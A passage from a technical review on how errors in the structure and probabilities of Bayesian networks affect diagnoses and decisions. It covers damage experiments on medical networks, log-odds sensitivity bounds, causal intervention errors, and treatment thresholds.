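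Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, replace the survey of experts with a survey of simulated people. Their example is a network of 8 variables and 99 independent parameters about what makes customers willing to consult an Ayurvedic doctor. A language model answers each question many times, in the roles of different people. The method then discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. Averaging won't remove errors that all the simulated people share, and there may be many of these, since the same kind of model produces all the answers.

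A later step in the method draws artificial data from the finished network and re-estimates the tables from them. Rahul and Chowdhury say this smooths out noise and makes the parameters consistent with one another. But the artificial data reflect only what the network already assumes, so this step cannot correct a number that is wrong about real customers. The added observations in Nafar and colleagues' method can correct the model's mistakes because they are meant to come from outside the model.

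In *Verifiable Parameterization of Bayesian Networks from Scientific Literature*, Gottal and Matthes (2026) use a language model to extract published statistics from scientific papers, not to estimate probabilities itself. They then calculate the network's probability tables from those statistics with explicit formulas. They compared five calculation methods on synthetic networks, where the right answers were known. The best were based on copulas, which are functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one. A reader can trace each number to a published result and check it, which is seldom possible with a probability that an expert or a language model gives from memory.

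## Experiments that damage the structure of Bayesian networks

Far fewer researchers have deliberately damaged a network's graph than have added noise to its parameters. The main experiment is the one Onisko and Druzdzel published in *Entropy* in November 2024. They found that a badly damaged graph gives much worse diagnoses, and they concluded that structure is more important than parameters. The finding is convincing for the kinds of damage they tried, but the conclusion requires comparing structural errors with parameter errors on equal terms, which they did not do.

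### Missing variables, missing edges and reversed edges

Onisko and Druzdzel learned eight networks from public medical datasets of 148 to 2,126 patient records. The networks had 10 to 35 variables and 14 to 63 edges. They treated each network as correct, then removed variables, removed edges or reversed edges, one after another, and re-estimated the probabilities from the same records after each change.

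They worked through each network in three orders: most important first, least important first, and random. A variable counted as important if knowing its value greatly reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis on average, and an edge did if the variable it pointed to depended strongly on the variable it came from.

Onisko and Druzdzel measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which they calculated for the most common diagnosis in each dataset. This area is the chance that the network assigns a higher probability of a condition to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect network scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5.

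| Damage | Share that most networks tolerated | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Variables removed | about 10% | Large losses if the most important go first |
| Edges removed | about 20% | Clear losses by 30–40% |
| Edges reversed | about 70% | Little loss in most networks, even with most edges reversed |

Removing the most important variables did the most harm, and three of the eight networks got worse as soon as the removals began. One was the Cardiotocography network, which classifies recordings of a fetus's heartbeat. Its ROC area fell from 0.94 to 0.83 after Onisko and Druzdzel removed the most important 20% of its 22 variables (about four), and to 0.64 after they removed 40% (about nine). Removing variables at random, or starting with the least important, did much less harm.

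Reversing edges noticeably harmed only the breast cancer network. With every edge reversed, so many edges pointed into the diagnosis that its table needed 299,376 separate probability distributions, and there were only 286 patient records to estimate them from. The structural error did harm here by making the probabilities too hard to estimate well.

### How the measure changed the conclusion

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers, Onísko and Druzdzel, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They removed and reversed edges in six networks, re-estimated the probabilities each time, and counted correct diagnoses. Removing half the edges lowered accuracy by only a few percent, and reversing edges hardly lowered it. They wrote that structure, like numerical precision, is "not that important".

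The researchers considered using ROC areas but decided against it because each one covers a single disease. They also saw a problem with counting correct diagnoses. With no edges, the Cardiotocography network was still right 78% of the time, because it called every recording normal and 78% of them were. They said the strongest test still to do was removing variables.

When they ran that test for the 2024 study, they first counted correct diagnoses again, and most of the networks again looked unharmed. The exceptions were the networks for the three datasets with more evenly spread diagnoses. The damage to the other networks showed only after the switch to ROC areas.

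The smoking and X-ray network shows what each measure can miss. Suppose the network diagnoses cancer whenever the probability exceeds 50%.

| What the network uses | Correct diagnoses | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and X-ray | 93.8% | 0.94 |
| Smoking only | 93.6% | 0.62 |
| X-ray only | 93.6% | 0.925 |
| X-ray only, with the false-alarm rate put at 5% instead of 10% | 90.3% | 0.925 |

Removing the X-ray greatly reduces the ROC area but barely changes the share of correct diagnoses, since calling everyone healthy is right for the 93.6% of people who have no cancer. The wrong false-alarm rate lowers the share of correct diagnoses because it leads the network to diagnose cancer in everyone with a positive X-ray, most of whom are healthy. The ROC area stays the same because those patients still rank above the ones with a negative X-ray.

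The harm from a missing variable may therefore not show up in the count of correct diagnoses, nor the harm from a wrong number in the ROC area. Onisko and Druzdzel used the ROC area to study structure and correct diagnoses to study noise, so each study used a measure that detects its own kind of error. They justify counting correct diagnoses in the noise study by arguing that noise also changes how common each disease appears to be, so any disease can be ranked most probable. This is a good reason for the choice, but it doesn't make the losses in the two studies comparable.

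### Does structure matter more than numbers?

The two studies also treated the damaged networks differently. After each structural change, Onisko and Druzdzel refitted the probabilities to the patient records, so the damaged graph always had the best probabilities available for its structure. In the noise study, they added the noise after fitting. Refitting probably makes structural errors look milder than they would be in a network built without data, which, taken alone, favors the claim that structure matters more. But refitting also changes what the experiment measures. A refitted network without the X-ray gives a smoker a 10% chance of cancer and a non-smoker 4%. Both figures are correct but based on less information than the full network uses, whereas a noisy network uses all the information but produces wrong probabilities.

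The order of removal matters at least as much. The largest losses came from removing the most informative variables first, whereas the noise was added to all the numbers at random. Random removal is closer to random noise, and it did little harm. The equivalent of removing the most informative variables first would be adding noise to the most influential numbers, such as those for the one finding that identifies hairy cell leukemia in Pathfinder. An expert is also unlikely to forget the most informative test for a disease, though people may well leave out something important that they have never thought to measure.

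There is no agreed way to equate a number of missing variables with an amount of noise. Renooij's *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal* offers a possible common scale for the removal of a single edge. Removing an edge from A to B means giving B the same probabilities whatever the value of A. Removal is therefore a constrained change of parameters, so its effect can be measured, like that of noise, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

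In Renooij's example, A is true 80% of the time, and B has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if A is false. Removing the edge between A and B makes 0.72 the best single probability for B, and the joint distribution then differs from the original by 0.08 bits. Keeping the edge but lowering B's probability when A is true from 0.8 to 0.62, an error of a factor of 2.4 in the odds, changes the distribution just as much.

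Two errors with equal divergence can still do different amounts of harm. The network also contains a variable C, whose probability is 0.58 after a certain observation. Losing the edge changes this to 0.52, while the wrong number changes it to 0.59, so the two errors are very different for a decision that depends on C.

Onisko and Druzdzel learned their starting graphs from the same records that they used to test the damaged versions, so an edge that reflects a coincidence in those records counts as correct, and removing it counts as damage. They acknowledge that relying on learned graphs is a weakness, but say that expert-built networks with matching patient data are nearly impossible to find. They also repeated the experiment with graphs from six learning algorithms and found nothing new. The finding that a learned graph can tolerate losing 20% of its edges may not hold for graphs drawn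 by experts. Renooij notes that experts tend to include too many edges, which could make their graphs even more tolerant.

The two studies also did not always use the same networks. Five appear to match, but the Cardiotocography network has 63 edges and 13,347 parameters in the structure study, compared with 41 edges and 534 parameters in the noise study. In the noise study, Onisko and Druzdzel wrote that networks may be more sensitive to the values of their parameters than people generally believe. This is in some tension with the structure study's advice to worry less about those values.

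The evidence does support the narrower claim that a diagnostic network becomes nearly useless without its most informative variables, and that refitting the probabilities cannot bring back the missing information. But good structure isn't enough either, since Pathfinder failed when it was given random probabilities. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* also reports that experts usually find it easy to say which variables are connected, but slow and difficult to supply the probabilities. If so, an hour spent on the probabilities might improve a network more than another hour on the graph, even if structural errors do more harm when they occur.

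### Experiments with both kinds of error

A fair test would introduce errors of the size people plausibly make into the graph and the probabilities of the same networks, then compare the resulting decisions. A few experiments do part of this.

Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, put structural and numerical errors into one network and tested how easily data would reveal each. Their invented network represented four hidden abilities of a doctor and the outcomes of five patients, and they generated outcomes for 1,000 simulated doctors. With the best of their three measures of fit, 100 doctors were enough to reveal a missing ability or a missing strong edge in the network as a whole. A moderate error in the probabilities showed only in the predictions for one patient, and only with at least 500 doctors. A missing weak edge was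 also hard to see in the network as a whole.

They measured how easy the errors were to detect, not how much harm they did. The result still matters when deciding what to check, because a large structural error is more likely to be noticed once data arrive, while a moderately wrong number can go unnoticed for a long time.

*CAFÉ* (2025) presents a method for checking whether a machine-learning model still uses information that its developers tried to remove. The method needs a causal graph and a fitted formula for each relation in it, and the researchers corrupted the graph and the formulas in turn. With 5% to 20% of the edges wrong, the method ranked influences with a rank accuracy of at least 0.89, compared with about 0.94 or 0.95 for the correct graph. But the error in the estimated size of the influences roughly doubled when 20% of the edges were wrong. Errors in the formulas also affected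 the estimated sizes before they affected the ranking. Some of the wrong formulas used the wrong form of relation, which is also a structural error, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate structure from parameters. It suggests that a user who needs only a ranking can tolerate a worse graph than a user who needs the size of an effect.

Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, tested language models on more than 10,000 questions about cause and effect. Their method, which has the model write out a causal graph before answering, got 80.7% of unaltered questions right. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when they altered the values of some variables, and to 71.8% when they swapped the values of a cause and its effect. The swap did more harm for all ten methods they tried. However, both changes corrupt the facts in the question, not the graph or its probabilities, and a swap can corrupt two facts at once,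 so the result does not show that structure matters more.

### Diagnosis and action need different things from a graph

Reversed edges did so little harm in these experiments because many different graphs can describe the same probabilities. For example, a two-variable network with an arrow from cancer to the X-ray stores how common cancer is and how often people with and without it have a positive X-ray. With the arrow reversed, it stores how common positive X-rays are (15.4%) and how likely cancer is after a positive result (39%) or a negative one (0.4%). Both versions give the same probability for every combination of cancer and X-ray result, so they give the same diagnosis for every patient.

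Even when a reversal changes the assumptions, refitting can hide most of the damage. Suppose smoking still points to cancer but the arrow between cancer and the X-ray is reversed. The network now assumes that smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have a positive X-ray, which is false. But the refitted table for cancer lists every combination of smoking and X-ray result, so a smoker with a positive X-ray still has a 51% chance of cancer. The answer changes only when smoking status is unknown, from 39% to 38%.

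The direction matters as soon as somebody acts. If a technician edits every X-ray to look negative, the share of people with cancer stays at 6.4%. The network with the reversed arrow predicts that it will fall to 0.4%, because it treats the X-ray as a cause of cancer. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, give the general rule for predicting the effect of an action from a causal graph. Acting on a variable does not affect its causes, and for any other variable y,

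P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here do(x) means that somebody sets the variable to x instead of observing that value. The sum runs over all values z of the direct causes of x. A wrong arrow can change which variables count as direct causes, and therefore which variables the calculation adjusts for.

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

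| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |

The drug helps both groups. In the correct graph, severity affects who gets the drug, so the formula averages over severity. It predicts that 70% of all patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 60% if nobody did. If the arrow instead runs from the drug to severity, the drug has no causes in the graph, so the network does no averaging. It simply compares the patients who took the drug, 58% of whom recovered, with those who did not, 72% of whom recovered. It would therefore recommend against a drug that helps both groups. The two graphs still make identical forecasts as long as doctors keep prescribing as before.

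Peters and Bühlmann count how many such predictions an incorrect graph can make wrong. A graph with five variables has 20 predictions, one for each ordered pair of a variable to act on and a variable to predict. In their example, reversing one edge makes eight of them wrong, the most that a single wrong edge can cause in a graph of that size. Adding one unnecessary edge makes none wrong, although a count of wrong edges treats the two mistakes as equal. Their count ignores the size of each error, which *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) takes into account.

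Unnecessary edges are harmless only if there is enough data to estimate the larger probability tables they create and there are no hidden common causes. In *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), a hidden variable affected both the action and its outcome, so the data could give only a range for the effect. The widest range was 0.01 to 0.41 with the correct graph and −0.23 to 0.59 with one extra edge. The second range still contains the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

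Structural errors can also ruin a plain prediction when every fitted number is right. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) covers people who assume a causal chain, such as salt affecting a blood marker that in turn affects lifespan. In the standard case of normally distributed variables, the chain implies that the correlation between its two ends is the product of the correlations along it. With two links of 0.7 each, the implied correlation is 0.49, but the true one could be zero. A researcher who is free to pick the markers can produce a larger error. Ten links of 0.988 each can imply a correlation of 0.88 between two unrelated things, and longer chains can bring the implied correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

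### Errors in graphs from algorithms and language models

The damage in these experiments was artificial, but real graphs go wrong in particular ways. Algorithms that learn a graph from data often test whether pairs of variables are independent given the values of others. Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma (2026) proved in *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle* that if even one test result may be wrong, no method can always identify the right Bayesian network. Some wrong results are almost certain with small medical datasets.

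Researchers have also begun to ask language models for the graph, with or without data, as in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025). The models seem better at judging which way an edge runs than whether it exists. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model averaged about 90% accuracy on the direction of edges but only about 70% on their existence. Its accuracy on existence was 52.2% for Alarm, a network for monitoring patients, and 43.9% for another network, Property.

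Some of these mistakes are understandable. A kinked breathing tube could plausibly contribute to a problem with blood flow in the lungs, but Alarm has no causal link between the two. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) describes a related mistake. Exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only through infection, but a language model that detects the connection may add a direct edge from exposure to the test. In a large graph, this produces many unnecessary edges.

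For diagnosis, these errors are fairly minor. Unnecessary edges mostly make the probability tables larger and harder to fill in, and wrong directions often do little harm if there are data to refit the probabilities. For a system that chooses actions, one edge in ten pointing the wrong way is a serious problem. Even then, the harm depends on the question being asked. In a simulated traffic scene in *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), leaving out the effect of signals on pedestrians hardly changed the accuracy of the answers.

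An imperfect graph can also be better than none. In *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026), a method for estimating treatment effects had a bias ratio of 0.517 when its graph was missing an important edge, compared with 0.883 for a similar method without a graph (lower is better). But when Xu and Fu gave their language model a randomly rewired graph, it answered 60.9% of questions correctly, compared with 65.3% with no graph. In the treatment study, estimates also varied more between training runs with the damaged graph, a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the right answer.

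## Mathematical limits on what a wrong number can do

The noise experiments gave different results partly because they used different networks, patients and levels of noise. Some of the pattern in the results follows from a mathematical limit on how far one wrong number can move an answer in any Bayesian network. That limit depends less on the size of the error in percentage points than on how close the number is to 0 or 1 and how confident the answer is.

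### How an answer depends on one number

The probability of a disease given some findings is the probability of the disease and the findings together, divided by the probability of the findings. Both of these are sums of products of table entries, and each product contains any particular entry at most once, so both are linear in that entry. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, set out the proof that if x is one parameter and f(x) is the posterior, meaning the probability of interest once the evidence is in, then

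f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

The constants a, b, c and d depend on the evidence and the other parameters. The proof assumes that when one probability in a distribution changes, the others are all multiplied by the same factor so that the total stays 1.

In the smoking and X-ray network, let x be the false-alarm rate, the chance of a positive X-ray in someone without cancer. The probability of cancer after a positive X-ray is then

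f(x) = 0.0608 / (0.936x + 0.0608)

As the false-alarm rate rises, the probability of cancer falls steeply at first and then levels off. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% lowers the probability from 87% to 57%, but raising it from 50% to 54% lowers the probability only from 11.5% to 10.7%.

In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013) call the bend in such a curve its shoulder and place it where the slope has a size of 1. Here the shoulder is at a false-alarm rate of 19%. Below 19%, a small error in the rate causes a larger error in the answer, and above 19% a smaller one. A parameter's sensitivity value is the size of the slope at its current value. It is 2.4 for the false-alarm rate and 0.25 for the detection rate, which is why a five-point error in the false-alarm rate did much more harm than the same error in the detection rate.

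A sensitivity value describes only the effect of small errors, so it can mislead near the shoulder. Van der Gaag and Renooij studied a network for cancer of the oesophagus in which an ultrasound scan of the neck had a 7% chance of showing a metastasis that is not there. For one patient, the sensitivity value for that number was 0.53, which looks harmless. It would have been 4.74 if the number had been 2%, and 0.07 if the number had been 20%. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore advise checking any number near the shoulder, even if its sensitivity value is low.

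The bend can also turn random errors into a systematic one. If the false-alarm rate is really 10% and experts are equally likely to put it at 5% or 15%, the network's answer is 57% or 30%. The average is 43%, but the right answer is 39%. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues saw something similar in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* when they varied all the parameters of a small brain tumor network at random. The computed probability of a tumor varied further upward than downward.

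### The limit in log-odds

Chan and Darwiche found a limit on the slope that requires no knowledge of the graph. If y is the answer, e is the evidence, and the parameter is the probability of x when its direct causes have the values u, the slope is at most

Pr(y|e)(1 − Pr(y|e)) / [Pr(x|u)(1 − Pr(x|u))]

The limit is 2.65 for the false-alarm rate, close to the actual slope of 2.4. For the detection rate it is 5.0, twenty times the actual slope, so the limit can greatly overstate the effect of changing a particular number. Chan and Darwiche proved the limit for parameters of two-valued variables. Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds*, showed that it holds for variables with any number of values, as long as the other probabilities change in proportion.

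A small change dp in a probability p changes its natural log-odds by dp / [p(1 − p)]. The limit on the slope therefore means that the log-odds of the answer never change faster than the log-odds of the parameter. Adding up many small steps gives Chan and Darwiche's main theorem, which covers changes of any size:

|ln O′(y|e) − ln O(y|e)| ≤ |ln O′(x|u) − ln O(x|u)|

Here O is the odds before the change and O′ the odds after it. If an expert's number is wrong by a factor of 3 in the odds, every answer the network gives is wrong by at most a factor of 3 in the odds.

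Their example is a network that models a fire alarm in a building. Fire or tampering can set off the alarm, and fire also causes smoke. The alarm makes people leave, which leads to a report. The prior probability is 1% for fire and 2% for tampering. If there is a report of people leaving but no smoke, the probability rises to 3% for fire and 50% for tampering.

Chan and Darwiche wanted the probability of tampering to be at least .65, and used their software to find which single change would achieve this. Raising the prior of tampering from .02 to .036 was enough. This raised the input by 1.6 percentage points and the output by 15, but the odds of both rose by the same factor, about 1.85. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds of tampering equal the prior odds times the strength of the evidence, which does not depend on the prior. An error in the prior of the thing being diagnosed therefore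 always reaches the limit.

The only other single change that worked was lowering the chance of a false report from .01 to .0047, which cuts the odds by a factor of 2.1. No change to any one number for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would have been enough. The theorem also limits how much a change can affect other probabilities. After the change to the prior, the probability of fire had to stay between .016 and .053, and it fell from .029 to .021.

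In a second scenario, there is smoke but no report, and the probability of fire is .25. Raising it to .50 triples the odds, so by the theorem, changing one number can do this only if that number's own odds change by at least a factor of 3. The software found five ways to do it.

| Parameter | Current value | Value needed | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of fire | .01 | .03 | 3.1 |
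| Smoke without fire | .01 | .003 | 3.4 |
| Prior probability of tampering | .02 | .80 | 196 |
| Report when nobody is leaving | .01 | .776 | 343 |
| People leaving without an alarm | .001 | .923 | 12,000 |

Only the first two are errors a sensible expert might make. The network is sensitive to those two numbers, but mistakes in the other three barely affect it.

The theorem also covers some structural errors. Without the arrow from smoking to the X-ray, the network used a false-alarm rate for smokers that was off by a factor of 1.7 in the odds, and its answer for a smoker with a positive X-ray was off by a factor of 1.6. A missing arrow can therefore do no more harm to this answer than the wrong number it causes. The theorem doesn't cover a missing variable, because the network then can't use that finding at all.

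### Confident answers and extreme numbers

The numerator of Chan and Darwiche's fraction is largest when the answer is 50% and shrinks toward zero as the answer approaches 0% or 100%. The denominator changes in the same way with the parameter. The table shows the most an answer can move, in percentage points, per percentage point of error in the parameter, when that error is very small.

| Answer | Parameter at .5 | Parameter at .01 | Parameter at .001 |
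|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 1 | 25 | 250 |
| .99 | 0.04 | 1 | 10 |

Confident answers are stable because a given change in log-odds moves them very little. Doubling the odds turns .50 into .67 but .99 only into .995. Chan and Darwiche ask how wrong a number can be if the answer must stay within five percentage points of its original value. If the answer is .9, the odds for any one number can be off by a factor of about 1.6. If it is .6, the safe factor is only about 1.2. They suggest that this explains some of the robustness that the 1996 experiments confirmed for answers of at least .9.

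*Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) includes a COVID-19 example that shows how hard it can be to change a confident answer. After positive antigen and PCR tests, the network gives a 1.1% chance that the person is not infected. To get this below 0.9% by changing the tests' detection rates, the paper's method raised one rate from 72% to 92% and the other from 95% to 97.5%.

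This stability is measured in percentage points, though. An error that lowers the probability of a diagnosis by only one point, from 99% to 98%, doubles the stated chance that the diagnosis is wrong, which matters if a doctor will operate only when nearly certain.

A small error in a parameter can change an answer greatly when the parameter is extreme and the answer is uncertain. In an example from Chan and Darwiche, sensor A is on with a tiny probability, say one in a million, and sensor B is off with the same probability. We then learn that both sensors are in the same state. Either both are on, which is very unusual for A, or both are off, which is just as unusual for B, so the probability that both are on is .5. If somebody had written 0 instead of one in a million for sensor A, the answer would be 0.

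Changing the parameter to zero moves the answer from .5 to 0, however small the change is. This is consistent with the theorem, since going from any positive probability to zero is an infinite change in log-odds. Rounding small probabilities to zero did so much damage in Hepar II for the same reason. An error of the same kind does limited harm if it leaves the probability above zero. Writing one in two million instead of zero, for example, would move the answer from .5 to .33.

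Amplification like this requires an observation downstream of the variable whose parameter is wrong. Renooij and van der Gaag point out that without one, the answer is a linear function of that variable's parameters, with a slope of at most 1. For example, an error of one percentage point in the share of smokers changes the predicted share of positive X-rays by only 0.05 points.

Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, use this shrinking to set a different kind of limit. They object that measures based on ratios of probabilities depend very heavily on small probabilities, which often matter little to a decision. They instead use the diameter of a probability table, which is the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows. In a network learned from a survey of Italian companies, the table for revenue growth has a diameter of 0.167, so no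 mistake about the factors in that table can move the predicted chance of growth by more than 17 points. This is more reassuring than the log-odds limit, but the shrinking applies to errors passing forward along the arrows. In diagnosis, where the reasoning runs backward from findings, a five-point error in the false-alarm rate moved the answer by 18 points.

### A network that proved sensitive

Van der Gaag and Renooij tested these ideas on a real medical network, which they developed with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. It estimates the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer, from I to IVB, using 42 variables and 932 probabilities. With no evidence entered, only 206 of the probabilities influenced the estimated stage. They then entered about 15 findings for each of 156 real patients, and for some the number of influential probabilities rose as high as 826.

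That count includes parameters with only a slight influence, so the sensitivity values are more informative. The highest reported value is 6.97, for the chance that a lung X-ray shows metastases in a patient who has none. An error of half a percentage point in this parameter would move the probability of stage IVB by about 3.5 points for the patient in question. Chan and Darwiche's limit allows a sensitivity value this high only for parameters below about 4% or above about 96%. Good medical tests often have error rates below 4%.

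Van der Gaag and Renooij say that their results contradict the earlier suggestion that such networks are highly insensitive to inaccurate numbers. They add that sensitivity seems to vary between applications. Kjærulff and van der Gaag also object to the averaging in the 1996 experiments. Results from one network can't show how common high sensitivity is, but they do disprove the general claim that rough numbers are safe.

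### When a small shift changes the top answer

Doctors often care less about the exact probability of each stage than about which stage is most likely. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore define the admissible deviation of a parameter as a pair of numbers that give how far the parameter can fall and how far it can rise before the most likely answer changes. They give four examples from different patients.

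| Patient | Parameter | Value | Sensitivity value for one stage | Range with the same top stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | CT scan shows lung metastases that are not there | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0 to 1 |
| 82 | CT scan shows nearby metastases that are not there | 0.02 | 2.07 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 120 | Tumor of a certain shape and length has reached a certain depth | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 to 1 |
| 63 | CT scan shows the tumor invading the space between the lungs when it has invaded no organ | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.048 to 1 |

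For patient 82, the parameter has a strong effect on the probabilities, yet it could be eight times as large without changing the most likely stage. For patient 120, the effect is much weaker, but halving the parameter changes the most likely stage. The difference comes from the gap between the two leading stages. If their probabilities are 41% and 40%, they swap places when the first falls and the second rises by just over half a point. Patient 63's leading stages were similarly close, and lowering the parameter by just 0.002 was enough to displace stage IIA as the most likely.

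The log-odds theorem gives a guaranteed safe range when there are only two possible answers. An answer with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, so it remains the most probable answer unless the odds of some parameter are wrong by a factor of at least 4. If a parameter is set to 0.1, its correct value can be anywhere between 0.027 and 0.31 without changing the top answer. (Renooij and van der Gaag print a range of 0.025 to 0.369, but their formula gives the narrower one.) There is hardly any guarantee when the top two answers are close. If their probabilities are 41% and 40%, an error of about 2% in the odds of one parameter could change which is more probable. How much a change in the top answer harms a patient depends on how different the treatments are.

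### Many wrong numbers at once

Real networks contain many wrong numbers. Applying the theorem to each in turn shows that together they can move the answer's log-odds by at most the sum of the changes in the parameters' log-odds. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, add up the disturbances from separate tables in the same way. The sum can be large even if every error is small, although random errors partly cancel, as in the earlier example with 16 findings.

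Suppose a diagnosis rests on 20 independent findings. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability with the disease divided by its probability without it. If each ratio is off by a factor of 1.3, each finding contributes an error of 0.26 to the natural log-odds of the disease.

- If the directions are random, the typical total is √20 × 0.26 = 1.17, a factor of about 3 in the odds.
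- If every error favors the same conclusion, the total is 20 × 0.26 = 5.2, a factor of about 190.

If the correct probability of the disease is 95%, random errors typically give an answer of about 85% or 98%. If the errors all count against the disease, the answer is 9%. An error of a factor of 1.3 is small by the standards of the noise experiments, which mostly used independent noise.

Some habits that experts share do less harm. An expert who exaggerates the strength of every finding makes errors in both directions if the findings disagree. With 12 findings for the disease and 8 against it, the errors partly cancel, leaving a net factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, toward the disease, which most of the findings already supported. The factor of 190 arises only if the errors all favor one disease or all count against it, for instance because the expert remembers mainly its most typical cases.

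Checking numbers one at a time can miss joint effects. In the building network, the probability of tampering is 2.87% when there is smoke and people are leaving. Chan and Darwiche wanted to lower this to 2.5% by changing only the alarm's probability table. Changing one entry meant shifting its odds by a factor of 2.7, but changing all four together meant shifting each entry's odds by a factor of only 1.6. Changing the entries together could also lower the probability to 1%, which no change to a single entry could do, so checking entries one at a time could wrongly suggest that the table is irrelevant.

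A full analysis of joint effects quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. According to *The YODO algorithm* (2023), the formula for n parameters requires up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ constants, which is about two million for 20 parameters. Newer methods avoid some of this work, and *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2021) reports a prototype that can handle several hundred parameters.

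In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) varied many parameters at once and measured each one's share of the resulting variance in the answer. In a network learned from a survey of about 31,000 Europeans on the pandemic, the ranking of parameters by this measure correlated only about 0.5 with the ranking by sensitivity value. For example, the share of 18- to 30-year-olds who got their information mainly from the radio had a sensitivity value of 0.16 but accounted for less than 0.2% of the variance. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli conclude that varying one parameter at a time exaggerates the importance of most parameters.

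They also measured how much of a parameter's influence came from its interactions with others. The largest interaction was modest in seven of the eight networks, at 2% to 8% of the variance, and reached 15% in Hepar II. But the method assumes that parameters vary independently, so it leaves out the shared errors that do the most damage in the example with 20 findings.

Salmani and Katoen's 2023 experiments come closer to testing shared errors. They searched for the smallest combined change to up to eight parameters that would make a network meet a given requirement. In a network for diagnosing printer problems, changing two parameters could not raise a certain probability to 25%, but changing four could. They then let one parameter stand for entries with the same value in several tables, so the entries had to change together. In one comparison, the change required fell from 0.135 to 0.013.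 The two searches were not equally thorough, so the exact ratio means little, but Salmani and Katoen found notably smaller changes in general when entries moved together. An expert who reuses one wrong estimate throughout a network can link entries in the same way.

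## When wrong probabilities or weights change the decision

The log-odds limit caps how far one wrong number can move a probability. How much harm that does depends on what people do with the probability, what they gain if they are right, and what they lose if they are wrong.

### The treatment threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient and C the cost of treating a healthy one, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of disease is p, the expected value of treatment is

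pB − (1 − p)C = (B + C)(p − t), where t = C / (B + C)

The doctor should treat whenever p is above the threshold t. If the doctor's estimate falls on the wrong side of t, the patient loses on average

|p − t| (B + C)

It makes no difference how far past the threshold the estimate went.

Suppose B is 4 and C is 1, so the threshold is 20%. A patient with a true probability of 25% should get the treatment. If a wrong number in the network lowers the estimate to 18%, the doctor does nothing, and the patient loses 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

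Now suppose the network correctly gives 25% but leaves out a finding that the doctor could use to divide these patients into two equal groups, one with a 5% chance of disease and the other with 45%. Without the finding, the doctor treats them all. Each patient in the 5% group loses 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so the average loss from the omission is 0.375 per patient. Better numbers elsewhere in the network can't reduce this loss, because 25% is already correct for patients whose finding is unrecorded. In this case the structural error does more harm than the wrong number.

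The result can reverse when one mistake is much worse than the other. If the disease is deadly and the treatment has little downside, B might be 99 and C might be 1, which puts the threshold at 1%. A patient with a true probability of 3%, judged at 0.5%, goes untreated and loses an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. Leaving out a finding would do these patients less harm, at most 0.97 each on average, because even a perfect test would only spare the healthy 97% a loss of 1 each from unnecessary treatment.

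More generally, among patients who should be treated, a wrong number that prevents treatment does more harm than the lack of a perfect test if the true odds of disease are more than twice the threshold odds. The true odds were 1.3 times the threshold odds in the first example and 3.1 times in the second. The wrong number in the second example was also much further off in odds, by a factor of 6 compared with 1.5 in the first, although the error was smaller in percentage points.

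### Flat maxima

Many wrong probabilities or weights do little harm even when they change a decision. The psychologists von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) explained why in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. They saw this lack of harm as a problem because experimenters were paying people to respond carefully, and careless people could earn nearly as much.

In one of their cases, a person reports a probability r for some event and is paid 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. If the true probability is p, the best report is p itself, and any other report loses (r − p)² on average. Reporting 0.6 when the truth is 0.7 lowers the expected payment from 0.79 to 0.78. Doubling the error quadruples the loss. Most choices along a smooth scale, such as the dose of a drug, are similar. The curve of expected value is level at its peak, which is called a flat maximum, so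 small errors reduce the expected value very little.

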